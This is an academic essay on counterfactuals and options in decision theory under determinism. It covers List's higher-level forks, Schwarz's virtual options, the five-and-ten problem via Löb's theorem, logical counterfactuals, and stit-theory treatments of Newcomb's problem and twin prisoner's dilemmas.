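A critic could object that this is still backtracking. Only s₂ leads to the beer, so the physical past would have been different, as Dorr says. List replies that the conditional is about drinks and should be evaluated at that level. He gives no truth value to "If they had taken the beer, their atoms would have been in state s₂", which mixes two levels. He also denies that higher-level forks merely reflect our ignorance of the physical details, because he thinks it would be unsystematic to count indeterminism as real only when it occurs in physics. A decision theorist can stay neutral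 on whether these forks are real, because the options are the same either way.

How σ groups states matters more. The fork would disappear if the higher-level description distinguished s₁ from s₂, or if it grouped s₃ and s₄ together as "drink in hand". List's rule is to use the level at which someone expresses the conditional, and this works well for most talk about people. But a programmer who describes the robot arm by its code and input leaves only one continuation open, while a customer who sees the arm as choosing a drink leaves two.

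Coarse descriptions also leave open some alternatives that aren't anybody's options. For example, they may leave open whether milk turns sour overnight, which the person doesn't choose. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, sets two further requirements for free choice: the agent must act on goals in an intelligible way, and its intentional mental states must cause its actions. These requirements exclude the milk's turning sour as an option, but they also bring causation into the account of what an option is.

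List's rule also leads to a backtracking answer in Newcomb's problem, even though the rule is meant to keep the higher-level past fixed. Suppose that the world is deterministic, the predictor is never wrong, and the player takes one box and gets the million. "The opaque box is full" is an ordinary higher-level sentence, so the higher-level history has to settle whether it is true. Once the box is full, the laws allow no history in which she takes both boxes. Any history in which she does must branch off before the predictor fills the box, and on that branch the predictor leaves it empty. So if she had taken both boxes, she would have got only $1,000, which is the answer that causal decision theorists reject.

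### Options that describe nothing

Even when it is clear what an agent can do, it can be hard to describe its options correctly. Schwarz imagines someone who finds a berry and can't tell whether it is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. It is a blueberry, so they can eat a blueberry. But if "eat a blueberry" were one of the options, its expected utility would ignore the risk of poison. An option shouldn't contain information the agent doesn't have.

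He considers several conditions on options. Three of them are:

- Ability: the agent can make each option true.
- Cover: for anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would bring it about if the agent chose it.
- Deliberational Certainty: the agent could rationally become certain of the option just by deciding on it.

Deliberational Certainty favours vague descriptions of options. You can't become certain that you will raise your arms just by deciding to, because you might be paralysed without knowing it. If "raise my arms" were an option, its expected utility would leave out the possibility that you are paralysed, and your wish not to be paralysed would give you a reason to raise them.

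Cover is a reason to describe options precisely. Schwarz borrows an example from Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory treats options as propositions. A marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he adjusts it when the wind changes. Each way needs its own option. But he doesn't know the exact forces in his joints, and he couldn't become certain of them by deciding how to aim.

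One could say instead that his options are inner decisions. "He decides to shoot at the target" is too vague, because it fits thousands of ways of aiming. But if we specified the exact forces in each decision, and someone offered him a prize for deciding on one particular combination, he would count as irrational if he failed to win it, although he has no idea which decision would win.

Schwarz concludes that no ordinary proposition can serve as an option, and he introduces virtual options. Suppose that L is a robot's motor command for moving left. We add a tag, L*, to the things the robot assigns probabilities to. L* doesn't describe the command or anything else in the world. When the robot chooses L*, it becomes certain of L*, and a reliable mechanism triggers L. The robot learns from observation what usually follows.

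For example, the robot may expect that if it chooses L*, it will move left with probability 0.8 and stay where it is with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is slippery, the 0.8 may fall to 0.5. If moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, the expected utility of L* falls from 8 to 5, so a different command with an expected utility of 6 would now be better.

This makes clear which alternatives the robot has, since an engineer can list its motor commands. There are exceptions, such as the case of a demon who strikes down anyone about to decide to turn left. Schwarz is inclined to exclude such cases by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

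His answer about consequences is less complete. The robot learns conditional probabilities, which can mislead it just as the record of evenings when the person sniffed the milk can. Virtual options also don't settle which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, because a causal decision theorist can use the tags with hypotheses about what depends on them, and an evidential decision theorist can use the tags with conditional probabilities.

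Schwarz's tags also don't help a program that knows what it will do. Suppose the program at the fridge is certain that choosing the tag Beer* would make it return "beer". If it is also certain that it won't return "beer", it must give Beer* a probability of zero, so it can't condition on it. Schwarz suggests that his tags might support the idea that agents should treat their choices as interventions from outside the physical order, but he leaves this open.

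### What the agent believed before choosing

Bonanno avoids the problem of certainty by modelling what an agent believes before it has chosen. His hotel guest, Bob, is in Italy and wants a hot shower. The left tap has no label. The right tap has a "c", which Bob thinks means cold, but it stands for *caldo*, the Italian for hot. There are four possible worlds in the model:

| World | Left tap gives | Right tap gives | Bob turns | Water |
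|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Cold | Hot | Left | Cold |
| β | Hot | Cold | Left | Hot |
| γ | Hot | Cold | Right | Cold |
| δ | Cold | Hot | Right | Hot |

Because of the label, Bob considers only β and γ possible. In both, "either I don't turn the left tap or the water is hot" is true, and so is "either I don't turn the right tap or the water is cold". He turns the left tap, which is rational given his beliefs, but gets a cold shower in α.

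Bob considers both β and γ possible, so neither conditional is trivially true for him, and material conditionals are enough to represent his reasoning. But the model takes his options and their consequences as given.

Bonanno also requires that if Bob considers some plumbing possible with one action, he considers it possible with every other action. In Newcomb's problem, this rules out the belief that the opaque box will be full if the player takes one box and empty if she takes both. Bonanno argues that agents who are really choosing must regard their choice as free, and so can't treat it as evidence about their circumstances. Evidential decision theorists would reject this. To meet the requirement, a player who knows that the predictor is never wrong would have to ignore that knowledge and consider it possible that she takes both boxes and finds the million.

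Once Bob decides on the left tap, he no longer considers γ possible, and every material conditional about the right tap becomes trivially true. Bonanno therefore uses a different rule after the choice. "If I were to turn the right tap, the water would be cold" is true if Bob believed the corresponding material conditional before he chose.

This rule explains why Bob turned the left tap, but it makes the conditional true even though the right tap would have given him hot water. A hotel manager who wanted to correct him would therefore need a conditional about the plumbing. The rule also requires the agent to have held beliefs before it knew its choice, and a program that works out its output before comparing any options has no such beliefs.

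### Choosing as finding out which world is yours

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, shminux (2018) takes the opposing view that there are no local alternatives, only complete possible worlds. On this view, making a decision is finding out which world is actual, and we are like a passenger in a car who watches the landscape, gets good at predicting what will come next, and mistakes this for steering.

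The view fits a deterministic world without requiring miracles or special rules about levels, and it gives no weight to outcomes that can't happen. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, shminux counts only two worlds, one where the player takes one box and gets $1 million and one where she takes both and gets $1,000.

The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between twins who know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A twin who defected while the other cooperated would get $1,001,000, but the twins can't choose differently from each other, so shminux excludes that world and compares only those that remain. In Ahmed's bet on the past, this method favours the bet that Suzie is certain to win.

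On this view it is easy to say what follows from an action, because the answer is whatever else is true in the world where the agent takes it. The difficulty is knowing which worlds to list. One commenter on the post asks how an agent is supposed to work this out from a description of its situation, and gives an example with two players who each choose 0 or 1:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
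|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The commenter worries that if both players try to enumerate worlds, each will have to simulate the other, and neither will finish. shminux replies that listing the four worlds doesn't require simulation, and that we can find the probabilities of those worlds by learning more about the players.

But the best choice depends on those probabilities. If player 2's choice is independent of player 1's, player 1 gets 1 more by choosing 0, whatever player 2 does. If the two choices always match, only the first and last rows are possible, and player 1 gets 8 more by choosing 1. So player 1 needs to know whether player 2 would also have chosen differently if player 1 had, and a list of four worlds doesn't contain that information.

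When pressed on this, shminux denies proposing a decision theory, saying that making decisions would require a freedom that physics rules out. That is consistent, but the post also claims that thinking this way helps people make better decisions. List argues against reading decision theory as a search for the only possible option. If only one option is possible, advising the agent to take it is trivial, and advising anything else means telling the agent to do something impossible. Decision theorists normally look for the rational options among several possible ones.

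The program at the fridge shows why these are different tasks. If a bug makes it return "milk" when beer would be better, then correctly identifying which world it is in includes identifying that it returns "milk". That fact is not a reason to prefer milk.

shminux and List disagree less about physics than one might expect. Another comment on the post describes a map from low-level to high-level states that is very close to σ. shminux accepts that such a map can be useful, and objects only to the idea that one physical state could lead to several higher-level ones. List doesn't claim that either, since his forks start from a higher-level state that several physical states can produce. What they dispute is whether a fork of this kind is a real possibility.

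### A shift in ontology

This kind of disagreement may arise because learning about determinism changes our ontology, our view of what the world contains. In everyday thinking, the person at the fridge has two real options, and the best choice is the better of the two. A deterministic world contains nothing that exactly matches this set of options, so we have to find something in it that plays roughly the same role. There may be several candidates, none of them perfect.

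Newcomb's problem shows how the candidates can conflict. Comparing the player's two actions seems fair only if the boxes have the same contents in both cases. But if we also keep the stipulation that the predictor is right, the contents must vary with her action. In most everyday choices, we can meet both requirements.

I find this convincing as an account of why people's intuitions conflict, but it leaves open which of the two demands to give up. If we go only by the problem's wording, counterfactuals become a matter of convention. Some people who accept the account hope to find guidance in the evolved instincts behind both demands. So far this has produced neither a list of alternatives nor a rule for what follows from them.

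Some critics object that no shift is necessary, because quantum mechanics suggests that the world isn't deterministic. But the agent doesn't choose the random events in an atom, and programmers can make a computer reliable enough that chance hardly ever affects its output.

Others object to starting with complete worlds. If a model of a situation can leave some details blank, then the agent's decision can be one of the blanks, and the options don't conflict until that blank is filled in. We needn't fill in the details in the order they occur. For example, we could fill in a decision and an earlier prediction of it together. This is an attractive way to allow local alternatives under determinism, but it still needs a rule for which details to fill in together.

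One could also object that counterfactuals have nothing to do with free choice. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. The game is deterministic, but we can still say what would have happened from a different starting pattern by changing the pattern and applying the rules again.

This is correct, but it concerns a change of input. We can find out in the same way what the program would return if the fridge contained only juice. But to compare the milk with the beer, the program has to work out what would follow if the same code, given the same fridge, returned "beer". Running the code again won't show this, because it will return "milk" every time.

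## Agents that can work out what they will do from their own code

A program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do. It may also prove something about the option it won't take, and that can lead it to choose badly. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It has its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay it exactly what it takes. Let A be the number of dollars it takes and U the number it gets. *Embedded Agency* gives the program this rule:

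1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The arrow is the material conditional, so "A = 10 → U = 0" means "either the program doesn't take the $10 or it gets nothing". If the search is long enough, it finds something that triggers the second step, and the program takes the $5 even though the $10 bill is worth more.

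### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the program looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA proves many facts about what programs do, and about what PA itself proves. Write ⊢ P for "PA proves P", and □P for the sentence of arithmetic that means "there is a proof of P in PA". This box has nothing to do with the counterfactual □→. Löb's theorem is:

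If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if PA proves that P is true whenever P is provable, then PA proves P. PA therefore proves □P → P only for sentences it proves anyway, even though we expect whatever it proves to be true. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

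The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists:

- If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P.
- ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- ⊢ □P → □□P.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct L so that PA proves it equivalent to □L → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that ⊢ □P → P. The argument goes:

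1. PA proves L → (□L → P), by the construction of L. The first two facts then give ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By the third fact, ⊢ □L → □□L. So ⊢ □L → □P.
3. We assumed that ⊢ □P → P. So ⊢ □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So ⊢ L and, by the first fact, ⊢ □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give ⊢ P.

### How the program talks itself out of $10

To apply the theorem to the program, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

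1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The program's search will find a proof in which x is greater than y, so the program takes the $5.
3. Its surroundings pay what it takes, so it gets $5. The first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true as well, because its antecedent is false.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. This reasoning relies only on the code of the program and its surroundings, so PA can reproduce it: ⊢ □P → P.
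6. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P.
7. The program finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step in this argument is correct. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true as a material conditional because the program doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it has proved that conditional. Giving the program more time to compute won't help, since it would only confirm a true sentence.

□P covers proofs of any length, but a real search has to stop. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) closed this technical gap by proving a version of Löb’s theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

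One could also object that the rule is rigged, because the agent takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies a program that treats the actions more equally. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy for responding to observations.) For each action, the program checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest payoff. The program has an oracle that correctly reports whether any given sentence has a proof.

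Suppose the program checks $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the program takes the $5, PA would also prove that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore that "A = 10 → U = 0". The program would find this proof before any proof of a higher payoff for taking the $10, so it would take the $5. So □(A = 5) → A = 5, and by Löb's theorem the program takes the $5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, objects that even if a proof exists, the program may not find it first. To predict its own choice, the program would have to know that no proof favouring the $10 comes earlier. If it ignores every proof except the one favouring the $5, its designer has simply built it to take the $5.

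Benson-Tilsen agrees that the derivation needs this knowledge, and proves that the program's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each bill. If the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10, there are nine pairs of first checks. When ties go to the larger bill, the theorem implies that the program takes the $5 bill in only two of them, when it checks $0 first for the $10 bill and either $5 or $10 first for the $5 bill. If it instead checks $0 first for the $5 bill and $10 first for the $10 bill, it proves by the same kind of argument that taking the $5 bill would get it nothing, so it takes the $10 bill.

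The failure isn't inevitable, but a program that chooses correctly may do so only because it happened to search for proofs in a favorable order. Looking for the shortest proofs first works in the simple case, since it is easy to prove that taking each bill yields its face value. But *Embedded Agency* points out that if we make the environment harder to predict without changing the payoffs, the legitimate proofs get longer and the shortest proof may be a spurious one.

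Checking proofs carefully doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a program that receives a proof from elsewhere, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. A malicious proof searcher can make this program choose badly by sending it a valid proof.

### A world where the code returns something else

In reply to the objection about search order, someone argued that the main difficulty doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. A program that takes the $10 for good reasons has to consider what would happen if it took the $5. But since its code leads to the $10, it is unclear what its reasoning would have been if it had taken the $5.

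Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, propose using logical counterfactuals, in which we change the output of the agent's decision algorithm rather than the movement of its hardware. In the five-and-ten problem, this should give the result that if the algorithm had returned "$10", the program would have got $10. They acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to formalise such conditionals. If an algorithm returned something other than what it does, some law of logic would have to fail, and we would need to know which one and how its failure would affect other algorithms.

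Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, which compare possible worlds, don't solve this problem. If the code actually returns "$5", there is no possible world where it runs correctly and returns "$10", so both accounts make every conditional that supposes it returns "$10" trivially true. It is then true that the program would have got $10 if it had returned "$10", and also true that it would have got nothing. Material conditionals caused the same problem.

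A small miracle in Nixon's brain could make him press the button, because what a brain does isn't a mathematical truth. A miracle could also make the program's hardware misfire so that its robot arm picks up the $10, but the code wouldn't have run correctly in that world, and such worlds can be a bad guide to choice. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Damaged circuits would have many other bad consequences, so going right looks terrible and the agent goes left. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that expected to choose well only after such damage would, supposing it chose well, pay a large sum to be reset.

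Uncertainty about its own hardware therefore doesn't help a program much. A slight chance of error gives every action a probability above zero, but the program then judges unlikely actions by what happens when its hardware makes an error. And a program that is 95 per cent confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the bad proof on the assumption that it does.

### Impossible worlds

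Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones so that conditionals with impossible if-clauses, or counterpossibles, can be false. Daniel Nolan proposed a theory of this kind in 1997, in which every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible world. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use his approach to distinguish two conditionals about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle:

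- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

The first seems true and the second false, even though squaring the circle is impossible. Timothy Williamson defends the traditional view that both are true, because it keeps the logic of conditionals stronger.

Huang and Wen think that earlier theories give up too much logic by treating every impossibility alike. They divide worlds into two groups. In logic-normal worlds, the rules of classical logic hold, even if some other necessary truth is false. For example, gold must have atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it had atomic number 50 and still reason in the usual way. In anti-logical worlds, the rules can fail. The model assigns each sentence a truth value separately, so P can be true while "P or Q" is false.

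A selection function then picks the worlds that matter for each if-clause, and the conditional is true if its main clause is true in all of them. The stronger of Huang and Wen's two logics requires the function to pick at least one world for every if-clause, so a conditional isn't automatically true when its if-clause is impossible. They prove that each logic has axioms from which exactly its valid principles follow, and that a mechanical procedure can test whether any formula is valid.

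This is enough to represent the conditional the program needs. We can build a model where "if the code returned '$10', the program would get $10" is true and "if the code returned '$10', the program would get nothing" is false, but we can also build one where it's the other way round. Huang and Wen treat squaring the circle as a logical impossibility, and a program's returning the wrong output seems to be the same kind of impossibility. If so, the selected worlds are anti-logical, and the ordinary rule for combining claims can fail in them. "The program gets $10" may then be false even if "the program takes the $10" and "the surroundings pay what it takes" are both true, so whoever builds the model has to specify the correct conditional.

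We could instead treat the output like the atomic number of gold, changing that one fact and reasoning classically about the rest. Then the payoff rule does give $10. But the old output follows from the code and the axioms of arithmetic, so we have to drop something else to avoid a contradiction. We could change the program's last step, the comparison that led to it, or a line of the code. The logic of counterpossibles doesn't determine which to change. Williamson and Sandgren's idea of preferring worlds with fewer impossibilities doesn't obviously determine it either, since each change could count as one impossibility.

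### Acting against the proof

Other researchers have tried to stop the bad proof without saying what an impossible world is like. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule now called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any payoffs, the program looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

The rule blocks the derivation. Suppose again that PA proves that the program takes the $5. PA then also proves that it doesn't take the $10, so the rule makes it take the $10. We can no longer show that a proof of "A = 5" would lead the program to take the $5, so we can't apply Löb's theorem. If PA proves only truths, the program never finds the kind of proof it looks for in this first step, and so never acts on the rule, because doing so would make the proved sentence false.

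Benson-Tilsen shows that the program can get the same result by checking the highest possible payoff first for every action. Among programs of this type, no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. But Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with the rule because the program seems to deliberately undermine its knowledge of itself, and a program that could edit its own code might remove the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to programs that use probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitely small value.

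*a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a more troublesome game to argue against Scott Garrabrant's idea that proof lengths can identify genuine logical counterfactuals. In the game, action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it isn't, while action 2 pays $5. The program takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays $10.

Suppose the program took action 1. Then there would be a proof that action 1 pays $10, and PA could prove that this proof makes the program take action 1. So PA would prove that the program gets $10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, and action 1 would pay nothing. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if the program takes action 1, it gets nothing". The program takes action 2 and gets $5.

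Yet PA is consistent, as almost every mathematician believes, so it seems clear that action 1 would have paid $10. Adding Nesov's rule to the program wouldn't change its choice, because the rule requires a proof that the program won't take action 1, and there isn't one. So the bad conditional here doesn't come from the program first proving what it will do.

Soares and Fallenstein found a different limit. They consider a procedure that starts from the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. When the procedure evaluates its own options, it is safe for much the same reason as Nesov's rule, because if it could prove that it doesn't choose some option, it would choose that option. But suppose it evaluates another program that always returns "Low", though it could apparently have returned "High", "Medium" or "Low" for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Since that program provably never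 returns "Medium", PA proves that if it returned "Medium" it would get 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "Medium". Acting against proofs protects a program's own choice, but it doesn't show what would have happened if another program had chosen differently.

### Random trials and selective forgetting

A program could also learn about its options by trying them. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each action at random with a small probability. If it faces enough similar choices, it will sometimes take the $10 and find out what happens. *Embedded Agency* adds that the program must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

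An agent that tries an action at random can still be misled about what would happen if it chose that action. Suppose an agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft but would never hire an agent that routinely steals. The agent could learn from its random trials that stealing is profitable, even though it wouldn't get the job if it chose to steal.

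*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent should forget some of what it knows. With a complete description of itself and its surroundings, only one action is consistent, so there is nothing to compare. We should therefore erase information about the agent until several consistent possibilities remain. In the five-and-ten problem, the program forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is

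5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

which is highest when p is 0, so it should take the $10. Every possibility it considers could be true of some agent, so no contradiction arises. The proposal also explains why Nesov's rule works as well as it does, by describing it as a trick for behaving as if one had forgotten.

The program must erase the belief that it maximises its payoff, or the $10 will again be the only consistent option. But it must keep the fact that its surroundings pay the amount it takes. The post considers a harder case, in which the payoff depends on both a program's output and how long it runs. If we erase everything but the output, we lose the running time, which also affects the payoff.

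A commenter objects that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. A rule for what to forget would settle logical counterfactuals, but so would a list of the correct ones. The commenter also thinks the proposal takes the point of view of a theorist outside the agent, whereas the agent has to make the judgment itself. The post's author replies that moral theories such as virtue ethics also leave a lot open, and that it is easier to explain why we should care about consistent possibilities than about inconsistent ones. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't help a program decide which of its beliefs to set aside, and the author grants that the method may work only when people apply it by hand.

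### Different code, or no fact at all

Two further proposals do without logical counterfactuals. According to the first, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. As in Bonanno's model, the agent can use material conditionals to choose while it is uncertain what it will do, but this proposal has no replacement for them once the agent knows what it will do.

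A program may become certain of its action before it acts, so the bad proof is still a risk, and the program probably needs something like Nesov's rule. The proposal also makes it hard to criticise anyone's choice. Once someone has worked out that the program will take the $5, they no longer have an informative conditional about taking the $10, so they can't use one to explain why taking the $5 is a mistake.

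The second proposal is that if the agent had acted differently, its code would have been different. Suppose the agent has read its code and takes the $5. If it had taken the $10, it would have read some other code, which programmers would have written for some other reason. This situation is logically possible, so we can reason about it without contradiction. The proposal also blocks the bad proof, which shows that *this* code doesn't return "$10", because an agent that accepts the proposal believes it would have had other code if it had taken the $10.

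The proposal is close to Dorr's view that if we had acted differently, the past would have been different, and it raises a similar worry about how different. Suppose a program has faced the same choice many times, and the left path has always paid $10 and the right path $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right in spite of all this experience. Programmers would write code like that only in unusual circumstances, and the payoffs might be unusual too. If the program thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that in such circumstances the right path pays $100, and otherwise $5, going right is worth

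0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

This is more than $10, so the program goes right and gets $5. Defenders of the proposal can reply that it is even stranger to imagine a payoff-maximising agent choosing the worse path. But the objection doesn't depend on which situation is stranger, because a consistent situation can still be a bad guide to what this program would get by going right.

### What a fork adds

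Local alternatives offer a simpler way to block the bad proof. Suppose the program represents its choice as two alternative steps, labelled "$5" and "$10", and works out a payoff for each before comparing them. Like Schwarz's tags, the labels don't describe the program's code or its output. A proof that the code returns "$5" therefore doesn't contradict the step labelled "$10", which remains an option.

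The bad proof depends on inferring "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" from "the program doesn't take the $10". That inference is valid for a material conditional, but a fork contains no such conditional, so the fact that the program won't take a step implies nothing about the step's payoff. The fork therefore adds a list of options that doesn't shrink when the program learns what it will do, and it prevents payoffs that come only from a false antecedent.

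A program that works out from its own code what it will do doesn't thereby learn the payoff of the action it won't take. Finding that payoff looks trivial in the five-and-ten problem, because the program receives whichever amount it takes. Applying that rule to each option gives $5 and $10, so the program takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen notes that one can evaluate actions in roughly this way, by plugging different policies into the environment instead of making suppositions about the agent's own output. This gives the right answers whenever the payoff depends only on the action. Benson-Tilsen doesn't adopt this method because the aim is to understand agents that can do more, such as recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

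The rule can be used only after someone has separated the program from its surroundings and left a gap for its action. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes this point about a similar repair, which stops the bad proof by keeping the program's code out of the axioms it reasons from. The commenter says this seems to solve the problem by "reintroducing a cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. *Embedded Agency* describes making such a gap as most of the work. The person who sets the problem can make the gap easily, because they described the surroundings first and added a program afterwards. But the program has only one description of the world, and its own code is an ordinary part of it.

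The answer can depend on where in the computation we make the change. Soares and Fallenstein mention environments where an agent might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. Suppose the program would have to run longer to arrive at "$10", and the extra heat would do $7 of damage. If we change only the final output, the step labelled "$10" is worth $10. If we also include the computation that would have led to it, the step has the same label but is worth 10 − 7 = $3, and the program should take the $5.

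Game theorists usually assume that when one agent changes its policy, the other agents' policies stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces this assumption with an explicit description of how the agents' policies and the environment may depend on one another, and uses it to evaluate each agent's alternatives. A program needs the same kind of information to compare the branches of a fork. For an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, finding that information is the original problem of saying what would happen if it acted differently.

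## Predictors and copies: when one choice settles events in several places

In the five-and-ten problem, the program's choice affects only how much money it gets. If somebody has predicted the choice, or a copy of the program faces the same one, the choice is also correlated with events the program doesn't cause.

Newcomb's problem is the simplest case to put on a branching tree. At moment m₀, the predictor either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. If the box is full, the player chooses at m₁, and if it is empty, she chooses at m₂. Two branches start from each of these moments:

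| Moment | She takes | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| m₁, box full | The opaque box | $1,000,000 |
| m₁, box full | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| m₂, box empty | The opaque box | $0 |
| m₂, box empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |

She doesn't know whether she is at m₁ or m₂, but in either case the prediction came before her choice, in a past that both of her branches share. Her local alternatives are the two steps from that moment, and taking both boxes leads to $1,000 more than taking one.

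The predictor's accuracy appears on this tree in the chances of her own actions. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to fill the box or leave it empty, and is right 99 per cent of the time. She has a 0.99 chance of taking one box at m₁ and a 0.01 chance at m₂. We don't use these chances when we rank her steps by where they lead. If the predictor could never be wrong, only one branch would start from each moment, and she would have nothing left to choose by the time she saw the boxes.

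### Ranking choices on a tree

In 2001 the logician John Horty worked out a way of ranking choices on a tree. Paul Bartha explains and extends it in his chapter of *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action* (edited by Müller, 2014). Horty gives each history a value and sorts the histories through a moment into states, one for each combination of choices the other agents could make then. One choice weakly dominates another if, within every state, each of its histories is at least as good as each of the other's. It strongly dominates the other if also, in some state, one of its histories is better than one of the other's. A choice is optimal if no other choice strongly dominates it. When there are finitely many choices, an agent ought to see to whatever all the optimal ones guarantee.

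Nobody else is choosing at m₁ or m₂, so each moment has only one state, and taking both boxes strongly dominates taking one. Taking both would still strongly dominate if the predictor acted at the same moment as the player. There would then be one moment with two states, full and empty, and taking both boxes would be better by $1,000 in each.

Dominance is a weak guide, though. In one of Horty's examples, an agent can keep $5 or stake it on a coin toss that pays $10 on heads. Gambling is better on heads and worse on tails, so neither choice dominates. Bartha defines two stronger rankings for such cases. The first compares the worst outcomes of any two choices that dominance leaves unranked, so it favours keeping the $5.

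The second ranking uses chances. Suppose the coin is fair and, depending on later events, a win would leave the agent with $9 or $10 and a loss with $2 or $3. The expected value of gambling is then at least 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $2 = $5.50, so she should gamble, even though the first ranking still favors keeping her $5.

Both of these rankings follow dominance wherever it applies, so they also recommend taking both boxes at m₁ and at m₂. Bartha suggests adding subjective probabilities for an agent who is unsure which moment she is at. Taking both boxes still comes out ahead, since it is $1,000 better at each moment and therefore $1,000 better on average. The rankings give the causal answer because they only compare histories that pass through the same moment and belong to the same state.

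### Two copies, four outcomes

Now suppose that two copies of one program, Left and Right, run at the same time in separate rooms. They receive the same input, and each returns "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Right cooperates | Right defects |
|---|---|---|
| Left cooperates | 3 each | Left 0, Right 5 |
| Left defects | Left 5, Right 0 | 1 each |

A complete description of the code and the input leaves only one possible outcome. A coarser description of the copies, like the one List uses for people, can leave open what the program returns. But the program still returns the same thing in both rooms, so the only two possible outcomes are that both copies cooperate or both defect.

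Stit theory assumes independence of agents, so its tree includes all four outcomes. Horty also assumes that if one agent had chosen differently, the others would have chosen as they did. Left can then reason that if Right cooperates, defecting gets 5 instead of 3, and if Right defects, defecting gets 1 instead of 0. Defecting strongly dominates for Left, and likewise for Right, so both defect and get 1 each. As in Ahmed's bet on the past, each comparison relies on an outcome that can't happen.

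Belnap called independence a "fierce" constraint because it implies that two agents can never have the same possible choices at the same moment. Once we remove the two impossible histories from the tree, each choice, cooperating or defecting, is the same set of histories for Left as for Right, so the copies violate independence about as thoroughly as two agents can.

### Stit without independence

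*Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot 2021) treats independence as an optional addition to stit models. Without it, each agent's possible actions still divide the possible next steps into groups, but a group for one agent needn't overlap with every group for another. In one example, two agents can both stay still or either can move alone, but they can't both move.

For the copies, we can now keep just two steps, "both cooperate" and "both defect". When Left cooperates, Right cooperates on every history in Left's choice, and might not have cooperated otherwise. By the deliberative definition of stit, Left therefore sees to it that Right cooperates, and Right likewise sees to it that Left does, even though no signal passes between the rooms.

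Horty's ranking no longer places either of Left's choices above the other. The states are still Right's two choices. The state where Right cooperates contains no history in which Left defects, and the state where Right defects contains none in which Left cooperates. Strong dominance requires a better and a worse history in the same state, so neither choice strongly dominates the other, and both are optimal.

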